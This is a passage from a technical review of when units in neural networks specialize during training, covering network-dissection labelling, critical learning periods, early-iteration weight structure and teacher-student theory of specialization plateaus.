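Khan and colleagues' first checkpoint came before object detectors appeared in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, and their second came after, so the two studies roughly agree on when objects appear. Khan and colleagues published no checkpoint between epochs 0 and 10, so they can't show whether a given neuron switched directly from detecting a texture to detecting an object or had no clear role in between. The spacing of the checkpoints doesn't explain why they found textures at the first one while Zhou and colleagues reported no texture stage.

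The choice of layer probably doesn't explain it either. Both groups studied the last convolutional stage of their network, where object detectors are most common. The networks differ more. A ResNet-18 uses batch normalization and has 17 convolutional layers along its main path, while an AlexNet has five. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalization to their AlexNet greatly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly silences units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. These comparisons show that training conditions affect the mix of labels, but not whether they affect the order in which the labels appear.

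The labelling method is harder to rule out as an explanation. Khan and colleagues repeated their analysis with Network Dissection and with MILAN, which describes neurons in short phrases. The three neurons they tracked still started close together and moved apart, which suggests that the general movement doesn't depend on CLIP-Dissect. Only neuron 373 behaved differently, because Network Dissection labelled it an amphitheatre and CLIP-Dissect labelled it a texture.

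But neurons can start close together without all detecting textures. Those near the middle of the map may have no clear role yet, because a neuron that fits every concept equally badly gives each one about the same weight, which puts it near the average of all the concepts. For example, suppose a neuron has an IoU of 0.04 with one of the 1,197 concepts and 0 with the rest. With $T = 0.01$, that concept gets only about 4% of the weight, and the neuron stays near the middle. At an IoU of 0.10, the concept gets 95%.

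ConceptEvo has a similar problem, because low diversity at epoch 0 could mean either that the neurons share a few simple roles or that most have no consistent role. If a neuron's ten top images have nothing in common, their average will be near the centre, and the averages of many such sets are only about a third as spread out as the images themselves. CLIP-Dissect provides better evidence for a texture stage, because some neurons passed its threshold with texture labels at the first checkpoint and none did with object labels.

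Network Dissection could easily miss a stage in which units detect textures. A texture label covers whole images, so a unit must respond strongly over at least 4% of their total area to count as a detector for that texture. Early in training, a unit that responds weakly to many kinds of stripes and grids might not reach the cut-off for any of them. Zhou and colleagues show that the response threshold also affects the kind of label a unit gets. Two units that were labelled as detectors of paintings and horses under the strict threshold were both labelled "brown" under a looser one.

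Network Dissection's texture labels are less reliable than its object labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 39% of the labels for texture units, compared with 75% for object units. A change from "texture" to "object" could therefore mean that the unit changed or that its first label was wrong.

The most likely explanation is that many units respond to simple patterns early in training, but too weakly or too broadly for Network Dissection to count them as texture detectors. One could test this by labelling every unit of a single network with both methods at the same closely spaced checkpoints. The main measurement would be the share of future object detectors that had a texture label first. If units that never become object detectors had texture labels just as often, textures would be a common early response rather than a specific step towards detecting objects.

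### Features that move between layers

All these studies follow units within one layer, but the information in those units could also move to another layer. Järve and colleagues looked for such movement in a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer at each checkpoint. This second network represents the layer's responses as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. They then matched features across layers and epochs by checking whether the same images activated them.

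A feature counted as migrating if the layer where it was easiest to detect shifted by more than one layer. Migration happened mostly early in training and mainly towards shallower layers. At most 4% of features migrated towards deeper layers from any starting point. Features in deep layers also settled earlier and more firmly than those in shallow layers, whereas Zeiler and Fergus saw the lower layers of their convolutional network settle first.

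The features also became more closely tied to single classes. Järve and colleagues found that 70 of the 825 features they examined at epoch 1 were specific to one class, compared with 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300. These features are combinations of many units, so the numbers do not carry over directly to channels. The study also didn't repeat the analysis with different random seeds.

If features migrate between layers in convolutional networks too, a channel could stop detecting a concept because an earlier layer has begun to detect it. Network Dissection would then show a change of label in the last layer, although the network still detected the concept. Labelling all the layers at each checkpoint would distinguish this from a real loss of the concept.

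## Critical periods and the first iterations of training

Units can change roles well into training, yet some disturbances do lasting harm only if they come fairly early. The same pattern appears in animals. A kitten that grows up with one eye covered may never see well with it, while covering an adult cat's eye for as long does little damage. Neuroscientists call the sensitive stage a critical period, and networks seem to have one too. However, the experiments don't establish that a network's units take on their final roles during that stage.

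### What counts as a critical period

To demonstrate a critical period, an experiment must show that a disturbance does more harm early in training than later, and that the early damage remains after plenty of undisturbed training.

Fast early change is not enough to establish a critical period. In the VGG16 that Park and colleagues followed, the diversity of concepts rose mostly in the first few epochs, but nobody disturbed the network to test whether delaying that rise would matter. Suppressing an early change can also have no lasting effect. The ResNet-50 trained with a selectivity penalty from epoch 0 recovered once the penalty ended.

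### Training on blurred images

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated cataracts in a convolutional network by shrinking the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again, which destroys fine detail. They trained the network on these blurred images for a number of epochs and then on the sharp ones for 160 more, the full training length for a network trained only on sharp images.

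If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times the normal error. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the stage when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blur that began much later did little or no harm.

Achille and colleagues also tried other disturbances:

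| Early training data | Lasting effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | severe |
| Random noise in place of every image | milder than blur |
| Images upside down | almost none |
| Class names swapped around | almost none |

Turning the images upside down or swapping the labels leaves the fine detail in place. An upside-down photograph still has edges and textures, and if all the dogs are labeled "ship", the network only has to relearn its last layer. It is more surprising that blurred images are worse than noise, since noise contains no information about photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because the network wrongly learns from blurred images that images have no fine structure.

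The effect occurs in more than one architecture. A ResNet-18 had an even sharper critical period, and a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits also had one. Adding convolutional layers made the damage worse.

Some early blur may even be useful. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with strong blur for 13 epochs, weaker blur for 27 and mostly sharp images for the remaining 160. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, but the average error on images with noise, fog and other corruptions fell by up to 8.30%. This result is compatible with that of Achille and colleagues, although the paper presents it as a challenge to them. Forty epochs is at the lower end of the harmful range, and much of the blur was mild. The schedule also kept about 20% of images blurred until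 the end, so the gain in robustness may come from this continued blur rather than from the early epochs.

### Does the damage last?

The damage depends partly on the learning rate. Achille and colleagues started at 0.05 and lowered the rate by 3% every epoch, so a network that first saw sharp images at epoch 100 began learning from them at only 5% of the original rate. Summed over its 160 sharp epochs, its learning rate came to about 5% of the undisturbed network's total. That share is 30% after 40 epochs of blur and 16% after 60.

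In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) tested whether the learning rate affects recovery from early training on blurred images. Training a ResNet-18 on heavily pixelated images first reproduced the loss of accuracy. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to sharp images almost eliminated that loss, and the network recovered better with larger new rates.

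Achille and colleagues had tried to rule out the learning rate as the explanation by repeating their experiment with a constant rate, and they still found a critical period. But they set that rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of their usual starting value. No network in either version was trained with large steps after a long period of blur.

The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because networks recovered from upside-down images under the same falling schedule. Blur seems to leave the network with more to relearn, and small steps then prevent that relearning. This kind of harm can also occur without missing detail. When Pawlak first trained the network on only 1,000 sharp images, it also ended up less accurate, and resetting the learning rate fully restored the lost accuracy.

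So the damage from blur is lasting under one common schedule and nearly reversible under another. Calling it permanent is too strong.

### Fisher information

To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues measured the network's Fisher information, which indicates how sensitive its predictions are to small changes in its weights. They used the total over all the weights:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\lVert\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\rVert^2\right]$$

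Here $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to class $y$ for image $x$. One draws a class at random from these probabilities, takes the derivative of its log-probability with respect to each weight, sums the squares of these derivatives, and averages the sum over classes and images. A weight with little Fisher information can change slightly, or even be removed, without much effect on the predictions.

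This quantity rose steeply early in training and then fell as accuracy levelled off, even though accuracy continued to improve slowly. The curve closely matched the network's sensitivity to blur at each epoch. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network first memorizes and then discards information, and that it becomes less able to reorganize itself as it does so.

Growing confidence is a simpler possible cause of the fall in Fisher information. In a classifier with two classes and one weight $w$, where the probability of the first class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98. A network that becomes more confident can therefore lose Fisher information without forgetting anything. The match with sensitivity is also only a correlation between two curves that rise and fall, and Achille and colleagues adjusted three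 constants to fit one to the other.

In an undisturbed network, the middle layers had the largest share of the Fisher information. Training on blurred images until epoch 100 shifted the balance towards the higher layers, and it stayed there after the blur was removed. When the blur was removed sooner, part of the share moved back. Training on upside-down images had no such effect. This suggests that long blur changes which layers the network relies on most, but the measurements don't cover individual channels within a layer.

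### What happens to the filters?

The only direct evidence about filters is a set of pictures in the appendix showing the first layer of three networks. In the network trained without blur, many filters had sharp contrasts between neighbouring weights. All the filters were smooth in the network trained on blurred images throughout, and in the one that saw sharp images only after the critical period.

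Elsewhere, Achille and colleagues write that deficits leave low-level layers "virtually untouched". They are describing the layers' Fisher information, so the two statements don't have to conflict. The network could depend on its first layer as much as before even though the filters have a different shape.

The smooth filters might be unfinished and still able to change. According to Chowers and Weiss's formula, a layer needs either many training steps or large ones to become sensitive to fine patterns. After long training on blurred images, the decaying learning rate schedule provides neither. If this is why the filters stay smooth, resetting the learning rate should restore sharp filters along with accuracy. Pawlak's experiments didn't examine this.

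### The first 4,000 iterations

Blur has to last about 40 epochs to do severe damage, or roughly 16,000 iterations. Frankle and colleagues studied a much shorter stage. They divided the first 4,000 iterations of their ResNet-20 into three sub-phases:

| Iterations | What happens |
|---|---|
| First 10 or so | Gradients are very large, and many weights change sign |
| Up to about 500 | Accuracy and the size of the weights rise quickly, while gradients shrink until about iteration 200 and then grow to a steady level |
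| 500 to 4,000 | The weights and accuracy keep changing in the same directions, but more slowly |

To find out which of these changes matter, they used small sub-networks. They trained the full network, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, and reset the rest to their values at an earlier iteration. They then repeated the process on the remaining weights, and after eight rounds 16.8% of the original weights were left. Sub-networks reset to their random starting values trained poorly. Those reset to iteration 500 did as well as the full network, and resetting to a point later than iteration 2,000 brought essentially no further gain.

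The weights therefore change in some useful way during the first 500 iterations. Because the sub-networks are sensitive to this change, Frankle and colleagues could alter the weights from iteration 500 in different ways and see which alterations removed the benefit.

### Keeping signs and shuffling weights

The first experiment combined the signs of the weights from one point in training with the magnitudes from another. Signs from iteration 500 with magnitudes from the random start were no better than the random start. Magnitudes from iteration 500 with the original signs kept part of the benefit of training. The signs mattered more by iteration 2,000, when keeping only the signs or only the magnitudes gave similar results, both worse than keeping the two together. Only 9% of the signs had changed between the two iterations, so changing a small share of them seems to have made a considerable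 difference.

The shuffling tests kept the same set of weights but moved them to different positions. In an untrained layer, this would only produce another random start. If training had merely made the weights larger or more spread out, a shuffle at iteration 500 would do no harm either. These are the results, where the size of a change is the standard deviation of the differences between the old and new weights:

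| Shuffle at iteration 500 | Size of the change | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Across the whole network | 0.144 | no better than the random start |
| Within each layer | 0.143 | no better than the random start |
| Within each filter | 0.092 | slightly better |
| Within each filter, among weights of the same sign | 0.049 | much better |

After a few hundred iterations, the position of each weight already matters. Frankle and colleagues shuffled all the incoming weights within each channel and found the same damage as when they shuffled whole layers. By then, a channel's later training therefore depends on how its weights are arranged.

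In the milder result, where weights are shuffled within filters, "filter" probably means a single three-by-three grid that connects one input channel to one output channel, since Frankle and colleagues treat a channel's incoming weights as a separate case. The shuffle would then change the pattern within each grid but not which channels are strongly connected. With 16.8% of the weights left, an average grid keeps only one or two of its nine, so shuffling the remaining weights can't change much. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that this smaller change could explain the milder damage by itself, so the result doesn't show that the connections matter more than the patterns.

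The results with random noise support this caution. Across all the alterations at iteration 500, larger changes generally led to lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.67. The combinations of signs and magnitudes fitted this pattern least well because they were about equally large but had quite different effects, so accuracy doesn't depend only on the size of the change.

These tests show that the weights have structure, but not that the channels have their final roles. Frankle and colleagues also found that the network can reach a similarly useful state without class labels. Training it for 40 epochs to recognize how far an image had been rotated worked about as well as 500 iterations of normal training, as did 40 epochs on blurred images with the correct labels. Random labels didn't help. Combining blur with the rotation task worked in a VGG-13 but failed in the ResNet-20. The useful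 early state therefore can't depend on channels having roles tied to particular classes.

### Critical periods in linear networks

Many features of the blur experiments could explain their results, including ReLUs, batch normalization and the learning rate. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) removed most of these in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* by studying networks with several layers but no ReLUs, trained at a constant learning rate.

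In their first model, an input passes through two separate pathways, A and B, and the network adds up their outputs. The task consists of several features, each with a certain strength $s$. Either pathway can learn a feature, or they can share it. Let $K_A$ and $K_B$ be the strength that each has learned so far. If the weights start small and equal across $D$ layers, the equations of Kleinman and colleagues reduce to

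$$\frac{dK_A}{dt} \propto D\,K_A^{\,2-2/D}\,(s-K_A-K_B)$$

and the same for B with the letters swapped. The last factor is the part of the feature that the network hasn't learned yet. With one layer, both pathways grow at the same rate. With more layers, the pathway that is ahead grows faster. (It also makes each feature slow to start, somewhat like the plateaus in two-layer theory.)

Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. Now block learning in B until A has reached 1, and then let both learn normally. The equation gives these final strengths:

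| Layers in each pathway | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

A brief disadvantage becomes lasting in the deeper networks. If the block comes after the two pathways have learned the whole feature, the last factor is zero and nothing changes. Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a four-layer network. Blocking one pathway early left all the features in the other, blocking it in the middle of training affected only the features the network hadn't yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect.

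The network still gave the right answers in every case, and only the location of the features changed. To study lasting errors, Kleinman and colleagues used a second task, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a table of 100 by 100 numbers. It first learned a table made up of ten underlying patterns and then one made up of five. When the network was given only 2,000 entries of each table, long training on the first led to larger errors on the second, and the increase was greater in deeper networks. With 3,000 or 4,000 entries, this effect disappeared. A network with one layer was unaffected, but only because it can't work out missing entries.

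A critical period therefore requires neither ReLUs nor a falling learning rate. It also doesn't require specialized units, because in a linear network one can mix the units of a hidden layer in almost any way and adjust the next layer so that the network still computes the same function. In these models, the pathway that carries a feature, or the number of patterns the whole network uses, becomes fixed.

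### Signs and distance from the start

Two other results seem to show networks settling early. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found in *Sign Lock-In* that most weights keep the sign they had at random initialization. In a convolutional network, 39,161 of about 43,000 weights (91%) never moved from clearly positive to clearly negative or the reverse. This happens because training usually changes weights in small steps, so a weight must pass close to zero to change sign, and few do.

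Sakai and Ichikawa also argue that sign changes are concentrated early in training. They prove that the probability of a weight changing sign at least $k$ times falls geometrically with $k$, apart from a small term for unusually large updates. This limits how often a weight changes sign, but a single change could still come late in training. Their evidence on timing comes from a transformer trained on an artificial language task, where the share of weights with a changed sign rose mostly early on and typically stayed well below half. The many sign changes that Frankle and colleagues saw in the first ten iterations of training a convolutional network also support the claim.

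A channel's role can change even if the signs of its weights don't. Suppose a channel takes input from two channels in the layer below, one that detects fur and one that detects wheels. If its weight on the fur channel shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and its weight on the wheel channel grows from 0.1 to 1, it goes from detecting mostly fur to detecting mostly wheels, though both weights stay positive.

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, propose a way to find the end of a critical period during training. They treat all the network's weights as one long list $\theta$ and measure how far its direction has turned from the random start $\theta^0$:

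$$d_i = 1-\frac{\theta^0\cdot\theta^i}{\lVert\theta^0\rVert\,\lVert\theta^i\rVert}$$

They plot this distance against the epoch, scale both axes by their maximum values and fit a straight line to every five epochs. The critical period ends when the line's angle drops below 45 degrees. For a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, this happened at epoch 24 of 200.

Fukase and colleagues, however, use "critical period" in a different sense, for a period that ends when a computationally intensive training method stops being worthwhile. In the ResNet32, using three randomly altered copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy by about one percentage point. They compared 200 runs that switched to one copy at different epochs, and switching at epoch 24 kept most of the gain. Switching then saves computing time, but missing a one-point gain is different from damage that later training can't repair.

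The 45-degree rule would also find an end point in almost any run. If the distance reaches its maximum at the end of training, 45 degrees is the average slope of the curve, and any curve that rises quickly and then levels off must eventually fall below its average slope. The rule detects when the weights begin to turn more slowly than average, whether or not a disturbance before then would do lasting harm.

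### From decisive early training to early commitment

The argument for early commitment is roughly that blurring the training images does lasting harm only if it happens early, so the network must fix something at that stage. On this argument, the network fixes the roles of its units, so the units of undisturbed networks must also commit early.

The starting point is sound if "early" means tens of epochs rather than the first few hundred iterations, and if the learning rate falls as usual. Blur did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, or about 12,000 iterations, long after the stage Frankle and colleagues studied.

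By epoch 30, the network had trained on sharp images for long enough to learn to use fine detail. If its filters had become fixed by then, they should have withstood the blur. Instead, the network seems to have lost something that it then failed to relearn. It could have failed because it had become fixed by that point, but small update steps would also prevent relearning, and Pawlak's networks mostly recovered when the steps were large again. In the linear networks, by contrast, learning stops because no error remains to drive it.

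Even if something becomes fixed, it may not be the roles of individual units. The Fisher information was measured for whole layers, and the linear networks have critical periods without any specialized units. The smooth first-layer filters are the best evidence that the units themselves change. But they come from fully trained networks, and two layers can both have smooth filters even if no filter in one resembles its counterpart in the other.

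The inference from these experiments to undisturbed networks has the least support. A network that has adapted to blurred images may get stuck in a way that never happens in normal training. None of these experiments tracked a unit's role from one checkpoint to the next, with or without a disturbance. Park and colleagues did track units in a VGG16, and the neurons were still moving between epochs 21 and 207.

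## What two-layer theory predicts about specialization

For a much simpler kind of network, theorists can calculate when individual units take on their roles. These networks have one layer of hidden units and learn to imitate a second network of the same kind. The theory predicts that the hidden units are interchangeable for a while, and that small differences between them then grow exponentially until each unit has its own role. Some details depend on the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its response), and some make sense only when there is a second network to imitate.

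### A student, a teacher and their overlaps

The standard model is the soft committee machine, a network that simply adds up the responses of its hidden units. One such network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels the data. The other, the student, starts with random weights and learns from those labels. If both have $K$ hidden units, their outputs for an input $\xi$ are

$$\tau(\xi)=\sum_{n=1}^{K} g(B_n\cdot\xi),\qquad \sigma(\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(J_i\cdot\xi)$$

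where $B_n$ holds the weights of teacher unit $n$, $J_i$ holds those of student unit $i$, and $g$ is the activation function. Each input is a list of $N$ independent random numbers. Early work mostly used sigmoidal units, whose responses follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, such as the error function (erf). Later work also covers ReLUs.

When there is a teacher network, a student unit's role can be defined as the teacher unit it matches. The overlap $J_i\cdot B_n$ measures how good the match is. Suppose the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. A student unit that copies one teacher unit exactly then has an overlap of 1 with that unit and 0 with the others. Let $R$ be a student unit's overlap with its matching teacher unit and $S$ its overlap with each of the others. The order parameter $R-S$ is 0 while the student units are interchangeable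 and 1 when each has copied a different teacher unit. For networks with two hidden units, *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) computes this difference separately for each student unit, which gives each one its own specialization curve.

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla (1995) showed that when $N$ is very large, the student's average error depends only on the overlaps between weight vectors. A few equations for the overlaps can therefore replace the updates of all $KN$ weights. They studied online learning, in which every example is new and is used for only one update. Time in their equations, written $t$ here, is the number of examples divided by $N$. According to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026), later work, including a 2019 paper by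 Goldt and others, has made this approach mathematically rigorous.

### The plateau

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three erf units learning from three, with a learning rate of 0.1. The error first fell quickly, then stayed almost constant for a long time, and finally fell to zero. During the plateau, all nine overlaps between student and teacher units were nearly equal. At the end, each student unit matched one teacher unit:

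$$\begin{pmatrix}0.26&0.26&0.26\\0.26&0.26&0.26\\0.26&0.26&0.26\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are student units and the columns are teacher units. Which student unit matches which teacher unit depends on the random initialization, so the 1s could just as well be arranged differently.

For a small learning rate, the overlap on the plateau is

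$$R^*=S^*=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}}$$

and the error for $K=3$ is 0.0203. A student with all its weights at zero would have an error of 0.5, so interchangeable units can remove about 96% of the error. Specialization is necessary only for the last 4%. In this model, then, a steep early improvement in performance is no evidence that the units have taken on separate roles.

The student units can differ on the plateau because each can have an additional component in directions that the teacher doesn't use, and these components usually vary from unit to unit. The units are interchangeable only in what they have learned about the teacher. By analogy, two channels could have quite different weights early in training and still be equally far from specializing.

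### Why small differences grow

The symmetric state is unstable. With ReLUs, this is because a student unit's slight lean towards one teacher unit reinforces itself. Suppose the teacher has two units, A and B, and the student's units respond to a mixture of both. When A is active and B is not, the student's output is too small, and the update pushes its active units towards A and away from B. A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that activate it, so a unit that leans slightly towards A is active more often in these cases and gets more of the updates that push it towards A.

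Filters can't specialize in Chowers and Weiss's linear model of the first layer, because every filter gets the same update. A non-linear activation function makes specialization possible, although other factors may also help to make real filters differ.

Near the plateau, the difference $\Delta=R-S$ grows at a rate proportional to its own size. For erf units and a small learning rate $\eta$, Saad and Solla's analysis gives

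$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,\Delta,\qquad \tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}$$

The solution is exponential growth from the initial difference $\Delta_0$:

$$\Delta(t)=\Delta_0\,e^{\eta t/\tau}$$

Setting $\Delta(t)$ equal to some threshold $\Delta_1$ and solving for $t$ gives the escape time:

$$t_{\text{esc}}=\frac{\tau}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_0}$$

The escape time therefore grows with the logarithm of one over the initial difference. For $K=3$ and $\eta=0.1$, $\tau$ is 21.7 and $\tau/\eta$ is 217. With a threshold of 0.1, this gives the following times:

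| Initial difference | Escape time $t$ | Examples if $N=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 500 | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 1 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | about 2,500 | 2.5 million |
| $10^{-12}$ | about 5,500 | 5.5 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the initial difference adds about 500 to the escape time. The formula leaves out the time the student takes to reach the plateau, and it becomes inaccurate once the difference is large.

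Inoue, Park and Okada (2002) point out in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that random initialization leaves overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A network with 100 times as many inputs therefore starts with differences ten times smaller. Saad and Solla's starting overlaps were all below $10^{-12}$, far smaller than random initialization would give in any practical network, which makes the plateau look especially long.

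### Is the escape sudden?

Suppose the initial difference is $10^{-12}$ and an observer can detect only differences above 0.01. The difference grows at a constant relative rate, so its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no distinct moment at which specialization begins. But the observer detects nothing until $t$ is about 5,000, and the difference then rises from 0.01 to 0.1 in another 500, which looks like a sudden change.

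Two-layer theory predicts that a unit's preference for its later role should already be growing exponentially before it is large enough to notice, but it doesn't clearly predict whether specialization will be sudden or gradual. Testing for this early growth requires closely spaced checkpoints and a measure sensitive enough to detect a weak preference.

ReLU units behave similarly in online learning. In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, Straat and Biehl (2019) solved the equations for a student network with two ReLU units learning from a teacher network with two. All four overlaps between student and teacher units stayed at about 0.52 during the plateau, and each student unit then came to match a different teacher unit. Simulations with 10,000 inputs agreed with the equations.

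The ReLU units escaped faster than erf units. Differences between the ReLU units grew at a rate of 0.24 times the learning rate, compared with 0.066 times for two erf units in Saad and Solla's formula. At a learning rate of 0.1, a difference grows tenfold in about 96 units of time with ReLUs and about 350 with erf. Straat and Biehl left out the terms that matter at larger learning rates, so the comparison holds only for small ones.

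### What changes the plateau

The plateau is longest when the roles are very similar. Inoue and colleagues varied the angle between the weight vectors of two teacher units and found that the plateau's length was roughly proportional to one over the cube of the angle, so halving the angle would make the plateau about eight times as long. If something similar holds for photographs, units should take longer to divide two similar roles between them, such as detecting edges at 40 and 50 degrees, than two very different ones.

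The plateau depends on the training method too. Inoue and colleagues also tried natural gradient descent, which sets the direction of each step using the Fisher information. With small enough steps, almost no plateau appeared, whatever the angle.

Adjustable biases can have a similar effect. West and Saad (1998), in *The role of biases in on-line learning of two-layer networks*, gave every hidden unit a trainable constant, like the $b_k$ in a convolutional filter. The symmetric stage almost disappeared when the task gave the units different biases to learn. Biases give units another way to differ, so they can help break the symmetry. A practical network that trains without a plateau therefore wouldn't refute the theory.

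Real images also differ from independent random numbers, because a few coarse patterns account for most of their variation. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) studies inputs with this imbalance. The symmetric plateau still occurs, and the error still departs from it exponentially.

In Saad and Solla's main example, the teacher units are equally important and the student units all specialize together. When some teacher units matter more than others, student units leave the plateau one after another, matching the most important teacher units first.

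The number of units also affects the result. Straat and Biehl trained students with three units on teachers with two. Both the ReLU and erf students learned the task perfectly, but they used the extra unit differently. With ReLUs, one student unit matched one teacher unit, and the other two both matched the second, each at about half strength. With erf units, the extra unit's weights shrank to zero. Two half-strength ReLUs that point in the same direction add up to one at full strength, but two half-strength erf units don't add up to one erf unit.

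When a student network with two ReLU units learned from a teacher with three, one student unit mainly matched one teacher unit and the other covered the remaining two, with an overlap of 0.94 for each. A unit can therefore still have two roles when training ends because the network has too few units, not because it is still specializing.

### Wide networks

Saad and Solla's equations apply when a network has far fewer hidden units than inputs. Convolutional layers are often much wider relative to their inputs. In a layer with 256 three-by-three filters and 256 input channels, for example, each filter takes 2,304 inputs, only nine times the number of filters. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt studied networks in which the numbers of hidden units and inputs grow in proportion, which is closer to this case.

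In these networks, the student learns the teacher's function in stages, starting with the linear part and then the quadratic part, if there is one. The student's units can fit both parts collectively, without any one of them matching a particular teacher unit. Specialization begins only when the student learns the more complicated parts.

A student network can reach zero error without specializing. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt trained one whose activation function had only linear and quadratic terms, and its error fell to zero as their theory for the unspecialized stage predicts. It had learned the teacher's weights only up to a rotation, which mixes the units without changing the output.

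For other activation functions, they followed the overlap $\omega$ between a student unit and the teacher unit it happens to match best. On the plateau, it grows approximately as

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=c\,\omega^{\,r-1}$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate, the width and the activation function. The number $r$ comes from writing the activation function as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. It is the lowest degree above two that appears in the sum. For tanh, another sigmoidal function, $r$ is 3. ReLU has no third-degree term, so its $r$ is 4.

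This growth is faster than exponential. Solving the equation for a ReLU network gives an escape time of about $1/(2c\,\omega_0^2)$, where $\omega_0$ is the initial overlap. The overlap takes three quarters of that time to double once, and all its later growth happens in the last quarter. The escape should therefore look even more sudden than in a narrow network.

Halving the initial overlap quadruples the wait before specialization in a wide ReLU network and doubles it in a wide tanh network, whereas in a narrow network it would add only a fixed amount. The best random match between a student unit and a teacher unit is weaker in a wider network, so greater width also lengthens the wait. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the width makes specialization take almost eight times as many examples with ReLUs and between five and six times as many with tanh. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt timed the onset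 of specialization in networks with up to 560 hidden units, and the results closely followed their formula.

### Specialization as the amount of data grows

A separate branch of the theory leaves out training time and describes what a network typically looks like after unlimited training on a fixed set of $P$ examples. The result depends on the number of examples per weight, $\alpha=P/(NK)$, and on the amount of noise in training, which the theory represents by a temperature, $1/\beta$, as in statistical physics. A set of weights with training error $\epsilon_t$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta P\epsilon_t}$, so at a low temperature (large $\beta$) the network almost always fits the training examples very well.

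Each value of $\alpha$ describes a different network, trained on a data set of a different size, so a graph of $R-S$ against $\alpha$ does not show how one network changes during training.

Sigmoidal units usually specialize discontinuously. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr calculated this transition in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) for erf units at high temperature, where only the product $\alpha\beta$ matters. With five hidden units, a specialized state first becomes possible at $\alpha\beta=44.3$ and becomes the typical state at 46.6. The unspecialized state remains locally stable up to 62.8, so a network could get stuck in it even when there is enough data for a better solution. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, the transition occurs at 69.1, where their formula implies that $R-S$ jumps from 0 to about 0.76.

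Two sigmoidal units are an exception. Their specialization begins at 23.7 and increases continuously, because exchanging $R$ and $S$ only renumbers the units. A jump requires at least three units. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik (1998) found in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* that for very large $K$, there is a jump at any temperature.

ReLU units specialize continuously even in large networks. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, studied networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. They found that specialization begins at

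$$\alpha_c=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}$$

At $\beta=5$, this is $1.257+0.571$, or about 1.83 examples per weight. As the temperature falls to zero, the first term disappears and the threshold approaches 0.57. For a network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, which has a million weights, specialization would begin at about 1.83 million examples at $\beta=5$ and about 570,000 in the zero-temperature limit. In that limit, Ahr and colleagues found that erf networks jump to a perfect solution at exactly one example per weight.

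Just above the threshold, $R-S$ grows as the square root of the distance from it. At $\beta=5$, Afanah and Rosenow's formula gives

$$R-S\approx 0.65\,\sqrt{\alpha-\alpha_c}$$

| Examples per weight above the threshold | $R-S$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.09 | 0.20 |

"Continuous" means that $R-S$ does not jump at the threshold, but it can still rise rapidly there because a square root is steepest at the start. The first 0.01 examples per weight above the threshold raise $R-S$ by 0.07, while going from 0.09 to 0.10 above it adds only 0.01.

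The equilibrium theory doesn't imply that ReLU channels specialize gradually during training and sigmoidal ones suddenly. Afanah and Rosenow say their calculation doesn't describe the course of training, and in Straat and Biehl's study of online learning, ReLU units went through a plateau and escaped it exponentially, as erf units do. When a network trains on ImageNet for 90 epochs, the number of training images stays fixed, so the network never crosses a threshold in $\alpha$. Testing the equilibrium prediction would require training separate networks on subsets of different sizes and comparing their units after training.

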